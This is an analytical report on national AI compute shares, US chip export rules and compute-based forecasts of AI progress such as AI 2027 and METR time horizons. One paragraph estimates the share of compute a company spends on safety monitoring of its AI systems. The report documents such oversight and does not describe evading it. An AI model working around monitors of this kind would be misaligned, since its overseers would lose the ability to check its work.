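|---|---|---|---|
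| Performance of known clusters in the country | about 75% | 15% | May 2025 |
| Compute delivered to the country | 72% | about 10% | 2022 to mid-2026 |
| Compute that the country's firms own | over 70% (five firms only) | just over 5% | end of 2025 |

The evidence for China is weakest in the first row. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's cluster data in its charts but treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

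Chip ownership also doesn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* added estimates of the compute that five leading developers use, regardless of who owns it.

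China has about 5, 8 or 12 per cent of the world's compute, depending on whether one counts the chips its firms bought openly, all the chips they hold, or all the chips they can use. Google's share, about 5 million H100e, was a quarter of the world total, so the total was about 20 million and Chinese firms' 5 per cent was about 1 million. That excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate gives 1.66 million, or about 8 per cent. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, which ChinaTalk thought in April 2026 made up more than a third of all the compute China could use. If they made up exactly a third, China's total would be about 2.5 million, or 12 per cent.

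This rough sum is close to the result in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which reports two independent estimates. One adds up the chips that China has bought, smuggled, made and rented, and the other works backwards from the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models. Both gave about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model to estimate that China rents roughly 1.2 million H100e, about a fifth of its supply, which implies a total of around 6 million. Some of the increase must be real growth and some must come from the change of method, but outsiders can't tell how much comes from each.

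A country's share also depends on the unit used. China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of their computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts, which gives China about 11 per cent instead of 5, because older and weaker chips need more electricity for the same FLOP/s. The ownership data include Huawei but leave out the smaller Chinese chipmakers. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Huawei together supplied only 62 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

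Some published rankings are wrong. Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, gave the United States 39.6 million H100e and put the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second in the world with more than 23 million. It credited the UAE with about 188,000 chips, which would make each chip as fast as 120 H100s. Yet The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at just over 15 million in January 2026. Voronoi's ranking almost certainly includes planned sites. Epoch AI's cluster table lists a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030, with 20 million H100e and a note that this is "a very rough estimate". TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* used the same table and got almost the same American total.

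### What governments promise

Governments state their compute targets in different units. The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 set a target to expand the state's AI research computing at least twentyfold by 2030. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. A plan that Chinese ministries published in October 2023 called for a national total of more than 300 exaFLOP/s (3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s) by 2025, with 35 per cent of it suited to AI.

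None of these figures can be compared with the others. A twentyfold increase can't be converted into a total without the starting point, which in Britain was small. Data-centre capacity includes buildings full of ordinary servers. The Chinese total combines AI machines with general-purpose ones, and the amount of hardware it represents depends on the number format. If the operations used 16-bit numbers, 300 exaFLOP/s would equal about 300,000 H100s, a fifth of the capacity of Colossus 2. The same total in a longer format would represent more hardware.

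Smaller programmes are easier to convert into compute figures. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* lists Japan's public ABCI 3.0 machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200s and a 16-bit peak of 6.22 exaFLOP/s. In *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP*, Raffel (2026) calculates that a Canadian fund of C$980 million might buy about 10,000 B200s, or 22.5 exaFLOP/s. South Korea says it is preparing 50,000 GPUs for its public sector.

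Raffel tabulated about 80 clusters that academics and other researchers can apply to use, and compared each country's total with its gross domestic product (GDP). Finland, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and the United States have far more public compute than the size of their economies would predict. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues list Italy among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. These findings can both be right, because Italy's Leonardo is large for a public research machine but small by company standards. Raffel's list would therefore be more useful to a government that wants its universities to do AI research than to one that wants to host frontier developers.

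A target also doesn't show when the chips will run. In June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI gigafactories, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was receiving its first Nvidia chips. By December the Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the Commission had delayed its formal call for proposals and that no gigafactory was under construction.

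### The measures in US export rules

The United States has had to define compute more exactly than anyone else, because its export rules decide which chips companies may sell to China. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length of each number, in bits

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800.

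A limit on TPP alone is easy to get round by selling more, smaller chips. The first rules, from October 2022, also covered how fast a chip could exchange data with others, and Nvidia responded by slightly modifying its chips to make the A800 and H800. A year later the government replaced that test with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. Splitting an advanced chip into four, each with a quarter of the area and a quarter of the TPP, doesn't lower the density, so it doesn't help a seller get round this test.

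In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for China and added a limit on memory bandwidth. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000, exceeds both limits. The bandwidth limit makes sense because inference depends heavily on memory. The number of units of a product shipped to China also may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. This is the closest the rules come to setting a ratio between the two countries' compute, but it applies to each product separately, so a two-to-one lead in H200s gives Americans little advantage if they have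 moved on to newer chips.

Until recently, Chinese firms could avoid these limits by renting computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, as companies built data centres there to supply computing to China. A ranking by location counts those chips toward the Southeast Asian countries that host them.

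A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 instead depends on who uses the computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company with a Chinese ultimate parent access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the total covers linked sites, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already told exporters in May that whether they need a licence depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United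 States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer is American.

The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had stopped enforcing. The Diffusion Rule also used cumulative TPP, but with much larger quantities. According to JD Supra, some buyers had to file a certificate for shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

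The new rule's effect depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk calculates that each 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. But the rule exempts compute used only for recommending content, and the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk also reads the rule as allowing Chinese firms to rent compute inside the United States. Officials would need the data centres' customer records to find out how much compute the rule had failed to stop, and the rule does at least require suppliers to ask about those records.

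### Compute as a workforce

These rules reflect the belief that a larger national total of compute brings power. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting chip sales is the best way to maximise the American advantage in compute. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), published soon after DeepSeek's early successes, expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year. It argued that this would matter less than people feared, because a country with less compute can still produce one excellent model but not many.

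RAND asks readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees" who do the work of remote colleagues. The number a country can deploy depends on its compute, and since the United States has roughly ten times as much as China, it can deploy about ten times as many. The arithmetic behind this can be written as

W = C × i × u ÷ w

where W is the number of AI workers, C is installed compute in FLOP/s, i is the share of it set aside for inference, u is utilisation and w is the FLOP/s that one worker needs. RAND compares only C. Its own chart shows the United States with 77 per cent of the world's compute and China with 12, a ratio of 6.4 rather than ten. To get from there to a ratio of workers, one has to assume that i, u and w are the same in both countries.

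The assumption about w is the least reliable. Developers with little compute have strong reasons to build models that need little of it, and American firms have sold access to very large models that reason at length. The table shows how hypothetical differences in w and u would change the result.

| Assumption | American AI workers for each Chinese one |
|---|---|
| The countries differ only in installed compute | 6.4 |
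| American workers need three times as much compute | 2.1 |
| Chinese chips reach half the utilisation | 12.8 |
| Both of these | 4.3 |

If American workers used more compute because they did better work, the second row would understate their value, and a headcount would be the wrong measure.

Evidence on hardware suggests a wider American lead. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, with 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index, says that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit FLOP/s grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the peak FLOP/s but 73 per cent of the capacity for agents, so they could support about 2.7 times as many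 agents per unit of peak speed as the other chips. US rules bar the best Blackwell chips from China, so a comparison in FLOP/s probably understates how many more agents the US can run. However, the index is calculated, and in a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3 one Blackwell system reached only about half of the predicted throughput.

An AI workforce in an American data centre may work for foreign firms. If a German insurer rents it, the cloud company's revenue stays in the United States, but the AI's work goes to the German economy. RAND's argument that a country's compute spreads AI "across its economy" holds only if domestic firms use that compute.

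### Hosting as influence

The Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues links influence over AI to hosting data centres, but most of its evidence is about how countries come to host them. The researchers built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries. The model compares the costs of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes with revenue over twelve years, and accounts for how long it takes to get a site running in each country.

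Speed matters more than any other difference between countries. In the model, the American site is worth about $10 billion over its life, and the table shows how much value it would lose under several changes.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| One year's delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three months' delay | $178 million |
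| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The chips cost much the same everywhere and make up most of the investment, so cheap land and labour give a country little advantage. A site takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Germany takes the longest and ranks last. The ranking is sensitive to these build times. An extra year of building would drop the United States from the top group to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, while India could rise from fifth to second by building a year faster.

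The researchers describe their conclusions as tentative because companies keep much of the data private. Their model is persuasive about where companies will want to build, but it does not test whether the host gains influence. A host government can tax a data centre, inspect it or cut off its power, but the November export rule shows that the country supplying the chips can decide who uses them in Malaysia without hosting any of them. An Oxford study in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta* found that only 33 countries host AI compute and that over 95 per cent of the world's AI chips come from American designers. For most hosts, influence over AI will therefore depend on good relations with the US government.

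Financial analysts have begun to treat national compute as an economic statistic. According to DigitalToday, citing Business Insider, a Morgan Stanley memo to investors proposes "Gross Domestic Intelligence" (GDI), a measure of a country's access to GPUs, networking equipment and data centres. GDI, as described, measures a stock of equipment, unlike GDP, which measures the value of what a country produces over a period.

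### Whether a country can become an AI oil state

In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that a large amount of compute is not always worth having. He lists four things a country might want compute for: running a few sensitive systems at home, such as those that manage the power grid; running all the AI its economy uses; training specialised models of its own; or training frontier models. These aims require different types and numbers of chips and different levels of security. A grid operator's system needs a small, well-protected site, while serving a whole economy may need many older chips. Leicht thinks most governments have chosen none of the four and are buying between 100,000 and 500,000 H100e without a plan for using them.

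A more ambitious goal is to export computing as other countries export oil. Exporters would have unusual leverage because customers can't stockpile AI output the way they store gas for winter. A large exporter could raise prices, rescue a country that had fallen behind, or change sides in a conflict between the United States and China. Leicht suggests that a country would need about 5 per cent of world supply to play this role, the share of a major oil producer in the 2010s. He expects the UAE to reach that share and thinks Saudi Arabia might, since both have energy, money and few obstacles to building. He is certain that the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea will not. The EU's gigafactories and France's larger projects would together provide perhaps 2 per cent of world supply.

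His figures show how quickly such a position erodes. He thought the UAE could have about 2 million H100e through 2026, which is 10 per cent of the world total of 20 million at the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.6-fold in a year, as peak FLOP/s did, the same chips make up less than 4 per cent a year later. An oil field holds its position much longer. A compute exporter must also keep buying chips, and the seller can refuse. Leicht replies that the lasting asset is the ability to get chips running quickly when other countries cannot. This fits the Carnegie model well and is a real advantage, though more like a landlord's than an oil producer's.

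### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Chinese AI models are less far behind American ones than the gap in compute might suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in compute at roughly 16 to one, yet finds that the best Chinese models score as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the lag at three to eight months. For Chinese and open models, Epoch AI estimates a lag of about four months and the UK AI Security Institute four to seven, though the institute looked only at cyber tasks.

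A large gap in hardware translates into a short one in time because the frontier moves so fast. Suppose that two countries have equally good methods and that one has R times as much training compute. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then

lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln G

With physical compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, G is 12. An advantage of 16 to one then gives a lag of 13.4 months, and doubling the advantage to 32 adds only 3.3 months. *United States vs China*, a financial news article (Heffernan, 2026), reports that IFP also arrived at about 13 months. The observed lag is 6.5 months, and according to the article, IFP attributes the difference to Chinese developers' distillation of American models. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, is among the companies accused of this, and China's embassy has called the accusations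 unfounded. The explanation is plausible, but the lag would also be shorter if the American lead over the compute that Chinese developers can actually use were less than 16 to one. At seven to one, the ratio in the customs data, the formula gives 9.4 months.

The short lag is poor evidence that compute has stopped mattering, but better evidence against using national totals to predict who has the best model. The lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio between two countries' compute, while the number of copies each can run is proportional to its compute. A country with a sixteenth of the compute may be half a year behind in quality but able to run only a sixteenth as many copies of an equally demanding model. ChinaTalk makes the same point about distilled or stolen models, which still take compute to run at scale.

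The reply applies better to AI run in China than to Chinese models in general. Most leading Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download, so an American company can run a Chinese model on American chips. China's compute limits how many copies of these models Chinese companies can serve, but not the total number running worldwide.

### Tokens, users and revenue

Measures of how the hardware is used rank the United States and China less consistently. The United States is well ahead in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. The United States also leads in users. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. The gap is wider than those numbers suggest, because someone who uses a chatbot once a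 month is counted in every monthly figure but in only about one weekly figure in four.

Chinese models sometimes lead when usage is measured in tokens. Heffernan notes that they often take the top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, because they are cheap and open. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and its customers shop around on price. Counting tokens also favors wordy models, as it does under Watt's Law. Measuring revenue has the opposite bias, since it leaves out people who download free models and run them at home or at work.

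Adoption by firms is closest to what RAND cares about, which is how far AI spreads through an economy, but it is hard to compare across countries. One survey may count a firm in which a single employee uses a chatbot, while another may count only firms that have built AI into their products. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* treats adoption and procurement as signals of demand, and does not convert them into market sizes unless the sources share definitions and dates.

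Even perfect data on compute use would not settle which country to credit with that use. Suppose a bank in São Paulo runs a Chinese model on chips that an American company owns in Virginia. The use is American if analysts go by the location or ownership of the chips, Chinese if they go by the origin of the model, and Brazilian if they go by adoption. An export official would look at the bank's parent company, a model developer at the tokens, and Brazil's finance ministry at how the bank used the answers.

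## How forecasters use compute to predict AI progress

Forecasters also use estimates of how much compute companies have to predict when AI will reach a given capability. They first project the supply of chips and the money available to buy them, then estimate how large a training run could be. They multiply that by the expected gain in algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, and judge what a model trained with that much effective compute could do. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes this approach to forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Users can adjust the model's assumptions and see how the forecast changes.

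### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario's compute figures come from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), and Europe 2031 later drew heavily on them for its own *Compute Forecast*.

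Dean first forecast that the world's AI compute would grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. Each year, better chips would multiply compute by 1.35 and higher production would multiply it by 1.65. He thought that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins a chip to its memory, would limit production. He expected capacity for both to double each year, but newer designs would also be about 1.2 times harder to make each year, so production would grow about 1.65-fold.

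He then estimated what share of the total the leading company would use and how much of that share would go into training. The table shows his figures for Agent-2, the model that OpenBrain trains between April 2026 and March 2027.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute during the run | | 38 million H100e |
| Leading company's share | 14% | 5.3 million H100e |
| Share of that used for training | 36% | 1.9 million H100e |
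| Useful operations in a year | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, 30% utilisation | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Dean rounds this to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a thousand times the training compute of GPT-4. If methods also improve threefold a year for four years, effective compute grows by another factor of 81, to about 81,000 times GPT-4's.

The calculation cannot show what such a model would be able to do. AI 2027 judged that separately, forecasting that AI would speed up research fourfold in early 2027 and 2,000-fold by the end of the year. Dean called his figures for chip production and distribution informed, but he called his breakdown of how a company would use its compute "a best guess".

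Dean guessed that the company would use 2 to 4 per cent of its compute for safety monitoring, assuming that a model needing a tenth of the inference compute would check half of the text. Monitoring would then use about 5 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers. OpenAI later put the figure for monitoring its own research agents at roughly 20 per cent, so a forecaster starting today would probably allow more.

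### How the forecast has fared

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Compute growth was mostly on schedule. Dean had projected that the world would have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and figures based on Epoch AI's data range from about 15 to 20 million. He also projected that the leading company would use an average of 1 million during 2025. That is consistent with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025.

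The possible exception was the largest training run. Dean expected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP to finish in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026. The graders were very unsure, but their best guess was that nobody had yet done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If they were right, the forecast was roughly accurate about when the chips would arrive but wrong about the size of the largest training run, because companies used the chips for other things.

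The lowest grade was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's researchers or programmers. The grade was low partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the starting point, uplift in early 2025. Eli Lifland, one of the graders, made the same point in reply to a critic at Second Thoughts.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 from the evaluation, so the higher grade is not evidence that Dean's hardware figures had become more accurate. They also left out the prediction for the largest Chinese company's compute because they had too little data.

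### Time horizons

The final step of a forecast needs a measure of capability. Many forecasters have used the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a person four hours, but it may finish them in minutes. METR also reports the horizon for an 80 per cent chance of success, which is shorter.

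These are hours of work, so a 16-hour task takes a person two working days and a 40-hour task takes a week.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 forum post, compares METR's horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It finds that task length rises in proportion to compute to the power 0.694, so ten times the compute goes with tasks about five times as long. If training compute grows fivefold a year, task length should grow by a factor of 5^0.694, or about 3.1, each year, doubling every 7.4 months. The table compares this rate with the trends METR has measured.

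| Source | Growth in task length per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Forum estimate, all models, with compute growing 5× a year | 3.1× | 7.4 months |
| Forum estimate, GPT models only, same compute growth | 2.3× | 10 months |
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| METR, models since 2024 (fit of January 2026) | 17× | 89 days |

The first estimate is close to METR's long-run trend. The recent trend is far faster, and the same relationship could explain it only if compute had grown about 60-fold a year.

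The comparison cannot show that compute has become less important. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the forum estimate already includes the effect of better algorithms. According to the post, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks. The fit is also loose, with compute accounting for about 73 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.73), and the version limited to GPT models has only four data points. Training compute figures were missing for o1, o3 and other leading reasoning models. One reader replied that two reasoning models, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie above a line drawn through the older GPT models. Reasoning training may increase the length of tasks a model can complete by more per FLOP than pre-training does. If so, a developer with more compute for reasoning training would still have an advantage.

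The 89-day figure has weaknesses too. It is based on only about two years of data, and METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. This doubling time is somewhat slower than the 89-day fit but about twice as fast as the long-run trend.

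The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's earlier set, and a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies. A model with a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks might therefore have one of 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on the company tasks. Models do even worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

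Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between AI performance on checkable tasks and on other work is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but these tasks matter most to a forecast of automated research. The difference is at least a good reason not to treat a model's horizon on checkable tasks as its horizon for work in general.

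### If compute grows more slowly

Companies may not be able to keep increasing their compute at the present rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would then happen to time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve as developers run more experiments, which also takes compute. After a short adjustment period, this gives

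growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ (gamma) measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. λ (lambda) measures how much additional experiments speed up the search for better algorithms, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If all three stay constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and horizons double every seven months. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, horizons would double every 14 months. In this model, algorithmic progress slows along with compute, so it doesn't make up for the slower growth in compute.

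The researchers tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models within each family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation, and 95 per cent after they adjusted for models trained on more or less data than was ideal for their size. They call this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line flattens a little at the top.

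One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections, under which the company's compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach that harder milestone later and more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

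The timing of the slowdown therefore matters a great deal. Horizons have grown faster since the paper appeared. If models can now do a week's work and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, they will be able to do a month's work in about seven months, around the middle of 2027. A slowdown that begins in 2028 would not affect that milestone but could delay later ones. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend much beyond a month of work, because AI may by then be speeding up AI research, and compute may start to limit progress around 2030.

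Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that developers have to wait longer for larger amounts of compute. A developer that needs less than $30 million of compute can rent it almost at once. At $3 billion, it has to wait one to two years for a data centre, and at $10 to $30 billion, two to three years for a very large one with its own power plant. Around $300 billion of compute requires a new chip factory, which takes four to five years to build. Investors must then commit money long before they know how well the previous generation of models will sell. The philosopher Toby Ord also expects limits on compute to slow progress.

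Spending shows little sign of this so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The argument could still hold, because the longest lead times apply to investments several times larger. But neither company can keep up that growth for long. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion.

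A company with less compute is also slower to benefit from its discoveries. The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* points out that a better algorithm only helps once the company has trained a model with it, which would take ten times as long with a tenth of the compute. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August 2026, the model predicted a somewhat slower takeoff (the period of very rapid progress after AI automates AI research).

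### Forecasting from outputs

Forecasters increasingly start with measures of what AI systems can do and infer effective compute from them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models' scores on many benchmarks onto one scale, as Ho and colleagues did in a 2025 study. The AI Futures Project now displays ECI by default instead of effective compute. Its reasons are that effective compute already depends on some measure of capability, and that it has become doubtful whether a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do.

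Compute remains inside the calculation. The group's model assumes that

ECI = a + b × ln(effective compute)

and sets the constants a and b so that the frontier stood at 161 points in August 2026 and was rising by 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, from fourfold growth in compute and threefold in efficiency, a tenfold increase adds about 14 points.

The August update changed how the group decides how much effective compute a milestone requires. The group's main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model now has three anchors for this milestone.

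The first anchor is the time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had cut his estimate of the required 80 per cent horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date for an Automated Coder more than six months earlier.

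The forecasters give the most weight to the coding uplift anchor. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. This date is sensitive to estimates that are hard to check. It moves to late 2027 if the doubling time is 3.5 months, a figure the group derives from Anthropic's staff surveys, and to 2030 if the present uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

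The last anchor is revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, and the forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement should add only a little confidence, because he chose the parameters for all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so pauses like OpenAI's in 2026 would delay the real dates without showing that the model was wrong.

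### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. In an appendix, they add researchers' labour to the model and find that faster labour growth speeds up progress even if compute growth stays the same. AI agents that do research could provide this faster growth, although they need compute too. Dean expected experiments to become the main constraint, and therefore forecast that the leading company would use only 6 per cent of its compute to run such agents in late 2027 and 35 per cent for experiments.

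In November 2026, METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up AI progress at Anthropic, after METR researchers had spent 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If this is right, capability does not simply grow in proportion to compute.

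The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it said could help competitors. METR itself cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate; the acceleration is clear only with unreleased models included.

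In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

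This is a large change to base mainly on one redacted report. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3, and AI were responsible for 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI would contribute a factor of 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already expected for the year. Mowshowitz is very worried about fast progress, but he still puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent.

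### Missing training-compute data

Better data on training compute would help settle these disagreements, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published an estimate for any frontier model released that year whose weights are not public. Forecasters therefore cannot extend the plot of task length against compute to the models that can complete the longest tasks, or tell whether recent progress came from larger training runs or better methods.

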